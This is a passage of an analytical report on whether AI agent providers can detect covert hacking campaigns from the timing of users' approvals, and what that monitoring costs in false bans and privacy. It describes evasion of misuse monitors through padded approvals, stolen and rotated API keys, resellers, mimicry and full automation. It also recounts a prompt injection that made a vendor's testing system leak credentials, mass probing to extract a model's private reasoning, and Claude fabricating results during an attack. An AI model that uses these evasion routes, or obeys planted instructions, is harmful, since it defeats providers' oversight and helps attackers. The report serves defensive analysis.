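None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, which would require the number of legitimate accounts and the true number of mistaken bans. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of all bans, but some wrongly banned users may not have appealed, or may have lost their appeals. Applying the 10.6% to every ban would give about 1.2 million mistaken bans, which is probably too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Some reversals may also have been second chances for users who did break a rule.

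The bans cover far more than hacking. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service as reasons for a ban. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse over a year. They left out cases with too little detail, but the number still suggests that such bans are a small part of the total. The published figures therefore don't give the base rate of covert campaigns or the error rate for hacking bans.

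### Mistakes that providers have confirmed

Providers have acknowledged several kinds of false alarm since the start of 2026. None of their statements mentions check-in times, but the cases show what happens to users when a detector is wrong.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that, early in the year, looked for suspicious cyber activity and routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but acknowledged that the monitors could flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

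At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program told users about the switch. OpenAI said other versions would do so within days. Until then, some users could have noticed worse results without knowing why, although API request logs recorded which model was used. Affected accounts could regain the stronger model by joining OpenAI's verification programme. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone. It planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so that one suspicious request would not affect the user's other requests.

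A second episode involved reverse engineering, in this case using an agent to work out how a device functions by reading its software. In autumn 2026, Codex users complained of warnings and bans for "cyber abuse". VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) quotes a public reply by OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni, who called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

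The reply confirms that OpenAI blocked permitted work, but it does not show whether any particular ban was a mistake. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted or whether banned users will get their accounts back.

In November 2026, Google suspended the account of a developer who was trying to use Antigravity, its coding agent. After the developer's post about the suspension spread widely, Google called it "a mistake on our part" (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). The company blamed systems meant to stop criminals from hijacking accounts and said the suspension was unrelated to the developer's use of AI.

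The Google case is a warning about one of the more promising uses of check-ins, which is spotting a stolen account by a change in habits. Such a system can mistake the real owner for a hijacker. The mistake can also affect much more than the owner's use of the agent, because a Google account gives access to email, photos and files.

### Matching the response to the harm of a mistake

A provider has options between suspending a flagged user and doing nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. For an agent provider, how to respond matters as much as when.

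| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent review by staff | A stranger reads their work | OpenAI's review of higher-risk accounts |
| Question to the user | An interruption, or a long wait if they are away | None found for check-in patterns |
| Weaker model | Poorer results, perhaps without explanation | Codex in early 2026 |
| Temporary loss of a model | Days of lost work, sometimes for a whole organisation | OpenAI's API |
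| Suspension of the whole account | Loss of unrelated services and files | Google's mistake in November 2026 |

How certain a provider should be depends on the harm of a mistake. Let $p$ be the probability of misuse, $B$ the harm that the provider prevents by acting against a real attacker, and $H$ the harm it causes by acting against an innocent user. Acting does more good than harm if:

$$\frac{B}{H} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

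With five check-ins, 1 in 22,000 flagged sessions is malicious, so the right-hand side is about 22,000. If an innocent user loses a week of work to a suspension, suspending flagged users is justified only if stopping the attacker prevents more harm than the loss of 22,000 weeks of work, which is over 400 years. Silently reviewing each flagged session for ten minutes would take about 3,700 hours of staff time for each malicious session found. A campaign like GTG-1002 might justify that much reading, but only if the provider had no better way to find it. The reviews would also expose the work of thousands of innocent people.

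Asking the user about the activity would take little effort, and it could help when someone has stolen an account or when an honest user doesn't realise what the agent is doing. It would be less useful against an attacker, who can answer that the work is authorised. The provider could instead ask for evidence, such as proof of control over the target. The provider should not treat silence as suspicious, because a user whose agent runs overnight may be asleep when the question arrives. If the agent were waiting at an escalation point, pausing only that action until the user replied would do less damage than stopping the whole job.

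Some providers already vary their responses. Google says that if someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it disables only that service, and only after a warning. OpenAI may return an error for a single suspicious API request if the customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain data. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, customers can lose access to the model for seven days, though they can ask support to restore it sooner. OpenAI carries out a human review and gives warnings before it restricts a single user rather than a whole organisation.

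### Verification for security workers

OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions intended to prevent harm have caused friction for people doing honest security work. OpenAI and Anthropic both have verification programmes meant to reduce that friction.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
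|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

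Individual applicants need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of real testing work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which addresses permission more directly than an identity check does.

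The programme helps established security teams most. A freelance penetration tester can get only Defense Access, because the higher tiers exclude individuals. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers, so a new or one-person firm would not qualify that way. People on the free plan cannot join.

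By default, approval also covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. Testing a client's systems requires separate approval, even though this is most of a penetration-testing firm's work. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's page, from October, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates, so some honest testers may be refused for reasons they cannot change.

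OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026. It accepts individuals and organisations, and a higher level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* states that individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware security key, a small device that confirms the owner is signing in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who do not meet the security requirement keep ChatGPT but return to standard access.

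The extra security is useful because a stolen account with relaxed safeguards would be especially valuable to an attacker. But it excludes honest people who lack the money, the documents or a compatible device. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

Verification would also solve only part of the problem with check-ins. Suppose security testers accounted for half of the 6,000 false alarms that fell on people with unusual rhythms in the earlier example. If the provider verified all these testers and stopped flagging their sessions, about 7,000 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, alongside the 9 true ones. Many would involve people with no reason to apply to a cybersecurity programme, such as a developer who has turned on auto-approve or a nurse who writes software after a night shift.

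## Could attackers change or hide their check-ins?

Attackers could easily change most features of their check-ins, and some have already moved their activity to places where a provider would struggle to trace it to them. No public report appears to describe anyone faking approvals to look like an honest user. This is little reassurance, because no provider has said it looks for unusual approvals, so attackers have had no reason to disguise them.

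### What each change would cost

| Feature | Cost of changing it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | A few seconds each | Reasoning from honest users' timings |
| Gaps and reply delays | Lost time to lengthen them; a person on hand, or a script, to shorten them | Reasoning |
| Human time share | Lost time if the operator only waits; skilled labour if they really read | Reasoning from GTG-1002's figures |
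| Time of day | Almost nothing for software | Seen in malware, not in approvals |
| Phase alignment | Extra check-ins, or a decision made outside the log | Arithmetic for extra check-ins; documented cases of outside decisions |

Adding approvals is the easiest change. Participants in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds to answer a prompt, so five more approvals would take about 40 seconds. If attackers normally check in half as often as honest users, an attacker with five check-ins could match the honest rate by adding five more, and the rate would no longer count against them.

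Adding review time takes more work, but only if the operator actually reviews. In GTG-1002, a ten-minute review of a four-hour run gave a human time share of 4%. To reach the 20% of the hypothetical coding session, the operator would have to spend an hour reviewing each run. Across 30 targets with one run each, that adds 25 hours of skilled reading. The operator could instead leave the agent waiting and read nothing. Each run would still take 20% longer, but the log would probably look the same as if the operator had done the review, since logs rarely record what a person did during a wait.

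The delay matters more to a thief with a stolen credential, who may have only hours before its owner cancels it, than to a spy who expects to stay in a network for months.

Earlier research on detecting intruders relied on their impatience. Intruders often hide their location by connecting through a chain of hijacked computers, called stepping stones. Similar timing on two connections can reveal that they belong to the same chain, but an intruder can add delays so that the timing no longer matches. *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection* (Donoho, Flesia and colleagues, 2002) therefore bases its method on the longest delay an intruder would tolerate. That limit is short for someone typing commands into a distant computer, but it would probably constrain someone supervising an agent less, because they already leave the agent alone for hours.

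Attackers have already changed the hours when their software is active. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes malware with a working-hours setting. The malware sleeps outside the chosen hours, which makes its connections less likely to attract attention. It was separate from the AI agent in that intrusion, so the case shows only that attackers can use a setting to disguise when malware is active.

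In the earlier example of phase alignment, all four check-ins fell within the tenth of the running time around escalation points, which had a one in 10,000 chance of happening at random. If the operator also checked in 12 times at other points, the chance that at least four of 16 random check-ins would fall in that tenth is about 7%, so the pattern would be weak evidence. A reviewer who could read what the operator had approved might still find the decision to enter a network.

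### Mimicry

Computer security researchers have studied this kind of disguise for more than two decades. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) examined a detector called pH. It monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. The detector learned which sequences of six consecutive calls a program normally made and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of an intrusion. In a mimicry attack, the intruder makes the harmful calls within a longer sequence that the detector accepts as normal.

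Wagner and Soto started with an existing attack on a file server. They could not hide it at first because it made three calls that never appeared in the server's normal behaviour. After they rewrote the attack to avoid those calls, a search program took a few hours to find a sequence that would raise no alarm. Of the sequence's roughly 135 calls, eight carried out the attack and the rest were padding.

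Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against what the detector had learned but did not run it as a live attack. They tested only one attack, one program and one detector, and did not measure how much skill a real attacker would need.

Unnecessary approvals would be the same kind of padding. The detector also ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the file that stores passwords. An approval log that records "accept" without the action has the same weakness. Wagner and Soto recommended monitoring the details too. For check-ins, that would mean recording the action and its target along with the time.

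They also assumed that attackers know how the detector works, because the code of any widely used detector will leak. A provider's detector runs on the provider's own servers, so it may stay secret for longer, but attackers can still learn about it by trial and error. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which ones would extract Claude's private reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Another company, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Neither case involved check-ins, but in both, a well-resourced company tested a provider's defences and adjusted to the results.

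### What happens once attackers know the rule

Attackers can learn from a published rule what to change, while most honest users have no reason to change anything. Suppose a rule flags sessions with few approvals, and at first it flags 60% of covert sessions and 10% of legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 6. The table shows how this ratio would fall as more of the attackers the rule used to catch learned to avoid it.

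| Share of those attackers who adapt | Covert sessions flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 6 |
| Half | 30% | 3 |
| Five in six | 10% | 1 |
| Nine in ten | 6% | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, a flag is slight evidence that a session is innocent, because honest users on auto-approve still trigger the rule and most attackers don't. The percentages are invented, but the same thing could happen to any rule that depends on behaviour an attacker can easily change.

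Adaptation could also spread quickly. The file-server attack that Wagner and Soto modified already included steps to escape a common kind of confinement, whether or not the target used it. Many unrelated attacks included the same steps, and Wagner and Soto suspected that people had copied them. Attackers now share agent frameworks too, and Anthropic found several groups using public ones such as PentAGI. If PentAGI's developers added a disguise for approvals, people who had never thought about detection would get it by default.

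A provider that tested a check-in detector on its past cases today would probably overestimate how well it works, because those attackers were not trying to fool one. In a more realistic test, skilled people who know the detector's rule would run authorized attacks, and the provider would measure how often they avoided detection and how much disguising their check-ins slowed them down.

### Stolen keys

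An attacker who uses a stolen API key doesn't have to make activity under their own name look normal. The French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 worked entirely on stolen keys, attacking European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14.

The hacktivist's software rotated between keys that their owners were still using, so each account's record mixed the attacker's activity with that of the owner's staff or software. In an earlier calculation, it took about 23 of an attacker's check-ins to multiply the estimated odds of misuse by 1,000. If those 23 were spread evenly over five keys, each account would have only four or five. Anthropic doesn't say how many keys or check-ins the campaign involved, so this example only illustrates the difficulty.

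GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies, switched to stolen keys partway through its operation. It planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which made the system reveal its credentials, including keys for several model providers. From then on, the group used the vendor's keys instead of its own to automatically run attacks against that vendor and unrelated targets.

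In such a case, the log of the attacker's own account would stop in the middle of the campaign, as if the user had finished or lost interest. The check-ins would continue in the log of the company whose keys were stolen. Anthropic points out that criminals can sell stolen keys, use them for computing power at someone else's expense, and hide behind them, since the provider attributes the activity to the keys' owner. Criminals would therefore steal keys even if no provider monitored check-ins, so the disguise takes no extra effort.

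### Resellers and relays

Resellers make a provider's logs harder to interpret because they stand between the user and the provider. Anthropic describes brokers who buy stolen keys and login sessions and supply them to reseller networks, which use each one until it runs out. The provider may see requests from many unrelated customers under one account, and a single customer's requests may be spread across many accounts.

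Even the user may not know which company's model is answering. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, and one long agent session could easily produce more. DeepSeek also relayed requests from some people who thought they were using a DeepSeek model in coding agents such as Claude Code. An operator's check-ins could therefore end up in Anthropic's records even if the operator had chosen a different provider, but under an account the operator had never heard of.

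Some attackers use an intermediary on purpose. The attacker in Unit 42's case sent requests for Claude Code and Codex through a third-party service to make them harder to trace. Zenity Labs, a security research group, set up a decoy version of such a service and in March 2026 recorded an outsider connecting a Codex agent to the decoy with the default placeholder key. If the server had belonged to a real company, the agent's activity would have appeared under that company's account.

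### Decisions and models outside the record

Attackers have to choose their targets unless they leave that to the agent, but they can do it outside the provider's systems. GTG-04001, a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, used Claude to write radio scripts and staff contracts. Anthropic concluded from the operation's reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning had happened offline, before anyone sent Claude a prompt. A hacking group could likewise plan in a meeting and then give the agent one long instruction. Unit 42 recovered no human input after the initial task in the agent session it reconstructed, although the agent switched from one type of target to another.

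Attackers who run a model on their own machines avoid the provider entirely, but they have to supply the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model. The gap in capability has been narrowing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in April 2026 GLM-5.1, a model that anyone can download, outscored Claude 4.6 on a test of finding software weaknesses. Attackers can also avoid the hardware cost. Sysdig, a security company, observed someone running an attack tool on a stranger's model server, which accepted requests from anyone, with no usage limit or charge.

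Full automation removes approvals, as in the exploit_agent case. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes another agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without asking anyone, using models it had hijacked. The researchers captured its instructions with a decoy that did not carry out the attacks, so the evidence covers the agent's design, not a successful campaign. Operators who removed approvals would lose control over the agent's work. GTG-1002's operators reviewed results partly because Claude invented some of them, and an unsupervised agent may waste days on credentials that don't work. These problems will shrink as models improve.

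### Why many offenders might not bother

Careful attackers could use these methods, but many attackers are careless. The agent in Unit 42's case exposed its owner's keys, target lists and session logs by starting a file server in the wrong folder. The attacker had been more careful elsewhere, for instance by emptying folders after use. OpenAI had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign, after repeated requests that broke its rules. The operator of the intrusion in Thailand also left folders open to the internet, which is how Hunt.io and Diachenko found the agent's logs. Cases like these over-represent careless attackers, because careful ones are less likely to end up in a report.

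Many attackers also seem to avoid unnecessary effort. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), which drew on two million attack signatures, found that people who attack in bulk prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit and are slow to adopt new ones. Such attackers might not disguise their approvals unless they kept losing accounts. But the study predates AI agents, which can do much of the tedious work. GTG-20006 already had agents rework its malware to escape detection, and an agent could presumably help disguise the approvals too.

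Imperfect detection can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks slower or harder. In *Detecting Stepping Stones*, Zhang and Paxson accepted that a diligent attacker can generally escape detection, but aimed to make doing so "painfully difficult". For check-ins, the difficulty would come mostly from having to actually review the agent's work. An attacker who slows down to look like a careful user also gives the victim and the provider's other monitors more time to detect the attack.

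Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that each time a defence forces an attacker to try again, it creates another chance to catch them. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, 20 attempts carry a 64% chance. Doubling the chance per attempt to 10% raises the total to 88%. These figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of detection, but an attacker whose habits look ordinary to one detector would probably escape it every time. The assumption would be closer to true with several detectors that rely on different evidence.

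Stolen keys and resellers call for a different response, because analysing approvals more closely can't show who gave them. Anthropic uses metadata to find accounts that belong to reseller networks and tries to trace them to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. When it detects signs of resale, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. If this separates the users' activity again, check-in patterns become somewhat more informative.

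Using check-ins only to rank accounts for review, and never as the sole reason for a ban, would also make the detection rule harder for attackers to learn. An attacker who lost an account would struggle to work out which habit had exposed them.

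## What would monitoring check-ins cost in privacy?

Ranking accounts by their check-ins would require a provider to record when each user was at the keyboard. Those times can reveal a lot about a person's life even without any text, and nearly all the people in the records would be innocent. That is a large loss of privacy for such a weak signal, except perhaps for accounts that other evidence has already made suspicious.

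### A week of check-ins

The table shows an invented week for a programmer who answers an agent's permission prompts by hand. The log contains no names, messages or file names, and its times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Day | First and last check-in | Longest gap between check-ins | Typical reply to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 07:04–15:31 | 11:02–11:48 | 9 seconds |
| Tuesday | 07:01–15:28 | 10:58–11:45 | 8 seconds |
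| Wednesday | 07:06–09:12 | 08:10–08:31 | 9 seconds |
| Thursday | 07:03–23:14 | 15:30–20:05 | 8 seconds by day, 2 at night |
| Friday | 09:48–15:33 | 11:01–11:46 | 8 seconds |
| Saturday and Sunday | None | None | None |

The gap at around 11:00 is probably lunch. If the programmer eats at one o'clock, they are two hours ahead of UTC, which fits South Africa all year and Germany in summer. If they eat at noon, they are one hour ahead. On Thursday they came back to work in the evening, and on Friday they started almost three hours late, so they probably slept in the ten and a half hours between.

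Wednesday is harder to interpret, because a long meeting, a medical appointment and a sick child would all look the same. Months of records would narrow it down. An absence every third Wednesday for half a year might be a course of hospital treatment. Someone who knew the programmer could often guess the right explanation. A user who never checks in between Friday evening and Saturday evening may be observing the Jewish Sabbath, although many people take that time off anyway.

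The two-second replies on Thursday night suggest that the programmer had stopped reading the prompts, but the late prompts may just have been trivial. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, so logs will contain fewer of these replies, but the programmer's typed instructions would still reveal their working hours.

### What telephone records revealed

In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested how much metadata can reveal. More than 800 volunteers gave them records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages. The records included phone numbers, times and call lengths, but not what anyone said or wrote.

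The researchers could still infer sensitive facts about some of the volunteers. Bownds (2016) lists examples including a relapse of multiple sclerosis, an abortion, and plans to buy an automatic rifle or grow marijuana. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), the researchers acknowledged that their dataset was small and unrepresentative. The dataset shows that such inferences are possible, but not how often they would succeed across a whole population.

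Approval times alone would reveal less than these records, because they don't show whom a user contacted. Many of the inferences depended on whom people called. For example, a call to a heart clinic suggests a heart problem. The difference is smaller if the log also names the agent's tools, as Claude Code's does, since a tool might have a name like "oncology-bookings".

*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that treating metadata as less invasive than content is partly a mistake. Machine learning can find patterns in metadata that expose sensitive information, and people use the word "metadata" loosely.

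### Three levels of intrusion

A provider could study aggregate statistics on check-ins, the timing of check-ins on each account, or the content of each session. Aggregate statistics are the least intrusive. No one can learn about a particular user from Anthropic's median turn length of about 45 seconds, and Anthropic left out groups of API activity that had too few tool calls or customers.

Records like the invented week are more intrusive because they follow one account through time. Reading content usually reveals the most. In Anthropic's study of expertise, Claude was able to infer people's occupations in about 70% of sessions from clues in the transcripts, such as file names and references to legal filings or clinical data. Anthropic published only aggregate results, but someone could use the same method to profile a named user.

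Monitoring approval times would often lead reviewers to read session content anyway. Approval times rarely show whether work is authorised, so a reviewer would normally have to look at what the agent did to resolve a flag. A timing detector would therefore also reduce privacy by causing people to read innocent sessions.

### How Anthropic studies usage without reading individual chats

Anthropic's tool for studying usage was originally called Clio and is now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns private conversations into general findings. To study check-ins, a researcher might ask how each person supervised the agent. The tool would then work as follows:

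1. Claude reads each conversation and answers the question, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups answers that have similar meanings.
3. The tool drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

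Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the answers from the first step and none of the group summaries.

The same steps would hide an attacker. Suppose a sample of 250,000 sessions includes one that resembles GTG-1002's work. If Claude describes it as a security test with approvals before each attack, the tool would group it with hundreds of genuine tests, and their summary would not reveal it. If the description is too unusual to fit any group, the session would form a group of one, which the tool drops. Lowering the minimum group size would keep that session in the results, but also the session of someone with a rare illness. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

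Anthropic therefore removes some of the protections when it uses the tool for safety work. It switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to individual accounts. This helped it find a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, and staff investigated the accounts before banning them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that the tool never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, but that does not describe these safety investigations.

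Aggregates can also leak information. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The tool suppresses the remaining category, but a reader can work out that exactly one conversation showed high frustration. A table of approval habits could similarly reveal that there is a single unusual user, although the reader would need other information to identify them.

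Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *CLIOPATRA*. They added malicious conversations to a local copy of Clio and recovered private details from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted. They argue that such tools need formal privacy guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system, because outsiders learn the study period only afterwards and random sampling would exclude most planted chats. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries it planned to publish, and the team identified no one. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attacks by researchers, or people they know, who learn a study's design in advance. Publishing only counts of check-ins would reduce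 the risk, because their attack extracted details from written summaries.

### Slow campaigns and short retention

Finding a single offender usually requires keeping records of individual accounts, and detecting a slow campaign requires keeping them longer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only when classifiers can examine many requests together. Since June 2026, the company has therefore required businesses that use its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and the models' outputs for 30 days.

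The table combines those rules with OpenAI's API documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Service | Standard retention of content | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to two years if flagged |
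| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Less by agreement; up to two years if flagged |
| Covered models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations; temporary zero retention for eligible businesses |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; approved customers can exclude content |

Anthropic keeps safety classifier scores for flagged chats for up to seven years. If the company treated an unusual approval pattern as a sign of a policy violation, a false alarm could lead it to store someone's work for two years instead of 30 days.

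Thirty days may still be too short for a campaign with few human decisions. In the earlier example, where attackers checked in half as often as honest users, about 23 check-ins multiplied the odds of misuse by 1,000. If an operator checked in once every ten days, collecting that many would take 230 days. A 30-day window would contain about three check-ins, which would multiply the odds by only about 2.5. A provider that wanted stronger evidence would have to keep more than seven months of timing data on everyone and link accounts that people may have kept separate for good reasons.

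Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them. This may not cover records of when prompts or approvals arrived. OpenAI applies zero retention to customer content and separately defines metadata without content as "system data".

After giving a customer written notice, OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for zero retention for that customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

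Both companies are trying to detect slow misuse without letting their staff read customers' content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. For customers with zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI receives only each alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full details.

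Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version that lets businesses store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

These arrangements could let a provider analyse check-ins without showing the times to its employees, though its software would still read the underlying data. They suit cases where someone has stolen a company's API key, since the company would want to investigate. If the company itself is running a covert campaign, sending it the flag would only warn the attackers. The arrangements also exclude ordinary consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans.

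### European data protection and log-keeping rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person. *Semantic alignment of the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive metadata model*, a paper on genomics databases, explains that metadata can qualify even if it identifies the person only when combined with other sources. Approval times attached to a named account would therefore normally count as personal data.

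The GDPR allows companies to collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars them from reusing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists preventing misuse as a purpose and mentions monitoring content to do so. Looking for covert campaigns would fit that purpose, but using the same records to find customers who work late and might buy a larger plan probably would not.

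A company must also have a legal basis for using the data. For misuse detection, it would often rely on its legitimate interests, which can include stopping fraud and protecting networks. The processing must then be necessary for those interests, and users' interests must not outweigh them. If content classifiers already find the same attackers, it is hard to argue that tracking everyone's check-ins is necessary. The earlier example, in which check-ins multiplied the odds by only 1.2 after a classifier's flag, would be weak evidence of necessity. No European court or regulator appears to have ruled on approval timing.

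Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand human involvement and contest the decision. A ban that deprived a freelancer of their livelihood might qualify as a significant effect. Having a reviewer approve every ban would not necessarily avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

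The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

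An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, so these duties would not require its provider to log approvals. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mainly requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The requirement that logs identify the people who verified the results specifically covers only certain systems that recognise people remotely, such as by their faces.

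### When employers reuse the logs

Employers may be more tempted than providers to reuse approval logs, because they know the people in them. A company might turn on logging to find stolen credentials and later use the logs to see who starts work late. Claude Code's exported telemetry can attach an employee's email address to every approval. Anthropic's new safeguards would also send misuse flags to the customer, which is often the user's employer.

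A manager might misuse some of these statistics to rank staff by performance. Experts' prompts led to more agent actions than novices' in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic rated expertise at the particular task, so a senior engineer new to the programming language Rust would count as a beginner there. Ranking staff by actions per prompt would lower the position of an employee given unfamiliar work, and might raise that of one who let the agent run without checking it.

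Ranking people by their approvals could also make them worse supervisors. If a company rewarded fast approvals, staff would have a reason to stop reading prompts. If it penalised two-second replies, they could look away for ten seconds and then click "yes". Someone who feared refusals would count as delays might approve a risky action. The log would then be less useful for detecting misuse, and the agent would be supervised less effectively.

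European law limits this kind of monitoring. The GDPR applies to staff as well as customers, and employees can rarely give valid consent because they may not feel free to refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer had monitored his personal messages. Those courts had not properly examined whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

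Once the AI Act's postponed rules take effect, AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance will count as high-risk, and employers will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using one. An AI system that scored staff by their check-ins would probably be covered, even if the coding agent that produced the log was not. National rules can go further. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Protection elsewhere may be weaker. New York State, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but this does not prevent the monitoring.

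### Safeguards

Monitoring would intrude less on privacy if the agent's software analysed check-ins on the user's own computer and sent the provider only a result. For example, it might report only whether the user's habits had changed sharply that week. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) proposed a similar approach for personal metadata, in which an outside service receives answers to its questions instead of the raw records. The provider's questions would need limits, because asking whether the user was active in each of the week's 168 hours would reveal most of their schedule.

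This approach suits honest users who want to know whether someone has hijacked their account. It is a poor defence against attackers who control their own computers, because they could alter the software to report that nothing has changed.

Keeping detailed times for a shorter period would protect everyone, including people whose devices can't run extra software. A provider could delete exact times after 30 days and keep only weekly check-in counts. The counts wouldn't show when the user slept, but they would still show a gradual drop in supervision. They also wouldn't show whether approvals came just before an escalation, which was the most promising timing feature.

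Records that cover a shorter period also limit how many people an investigation reaches. Discussing the telephone study, Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could reduce how many people are caught up in government searches of call records. The same would apply to a provider that followed links from one suspicious account to others.

Providers could also require evidence besides timing before anyone opens a user's content. In the earlier example with five check-ins, a reviewer who relied on timing alone would read about 22,000 innocent sessions for every malicious one. If a content classifier first narrowed the sessions to a group in which one in ten was malicious, and the reviewer opened only those, the reviewer would read nine innocent sessions for every malicious one.

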